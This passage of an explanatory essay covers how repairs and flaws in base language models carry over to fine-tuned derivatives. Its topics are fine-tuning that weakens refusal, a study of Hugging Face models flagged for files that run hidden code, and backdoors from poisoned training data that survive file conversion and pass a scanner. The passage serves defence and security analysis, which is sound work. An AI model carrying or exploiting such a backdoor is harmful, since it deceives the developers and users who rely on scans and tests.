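Adding the weight changes from the old fine-tuning to the new base often performs about as well as fine-tuning the new base directly, with no further training. The result equals the old product plus the difference between the new and old bases, so the developer is adding the base model's repair to the existing product. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes a way to train adapters so that they keep working when the base changes. The method works if the new base is a further-trained version of the old one, but not if the maker has pretrained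 a new model from scratch, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Good performance after such an update doesn't prove that the repair still works. The developer's own changes may interfere with the repair, just as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. For the same reason, Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of a base model reveals little about its derivatives. This claim is too strong for some flaws, since a derivative can't inherit a backdoor that its base never had. But for refusal, a company needs to retest its own product after every update.

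Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence on how many derivatives adopt repairs, although for a different kind of flaw. They studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly because loading the model's file could run hidden code on the user's computer. A safer file format prevents this. They found 419 derivatives of 136 flagged models. Apart from models made for software tests, the flagged model that appeared most often in other people's code was a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Only four of its 24 derivatives used the safer format.

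That is a count at one moment, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone updated. Some of the other 20 may be abandoned experiments, and the four may have used the safer format from the start. But the result is discouraging, because saving a model in another format requires no training and leaves its behaviour unchanged, whereas repairing learned behaviour takes a developer much more work. Warnings also seem to have little effect on people who use flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places where open-source programs loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose them to the flaw, and in 553 the code lacked the relevant protection or switched it off.

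A scanner can find dangerous code in a model file, and converting the file to a safer format removes it. But a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data would remain in the weights after conversion, and the scanner in this study doesn't look for poisoned data. A derivative in the safer format could therefore pass the scan and still carry a backdoor from its base.

Updating quickly is also risky, because if an attacker poisons a new release, the companies that update most promptly are affected first. A company can reduce that risk by testing the new version alongside the old one before switching, but its customers stay exposed to the flaw the update was meant to fix until it switches.
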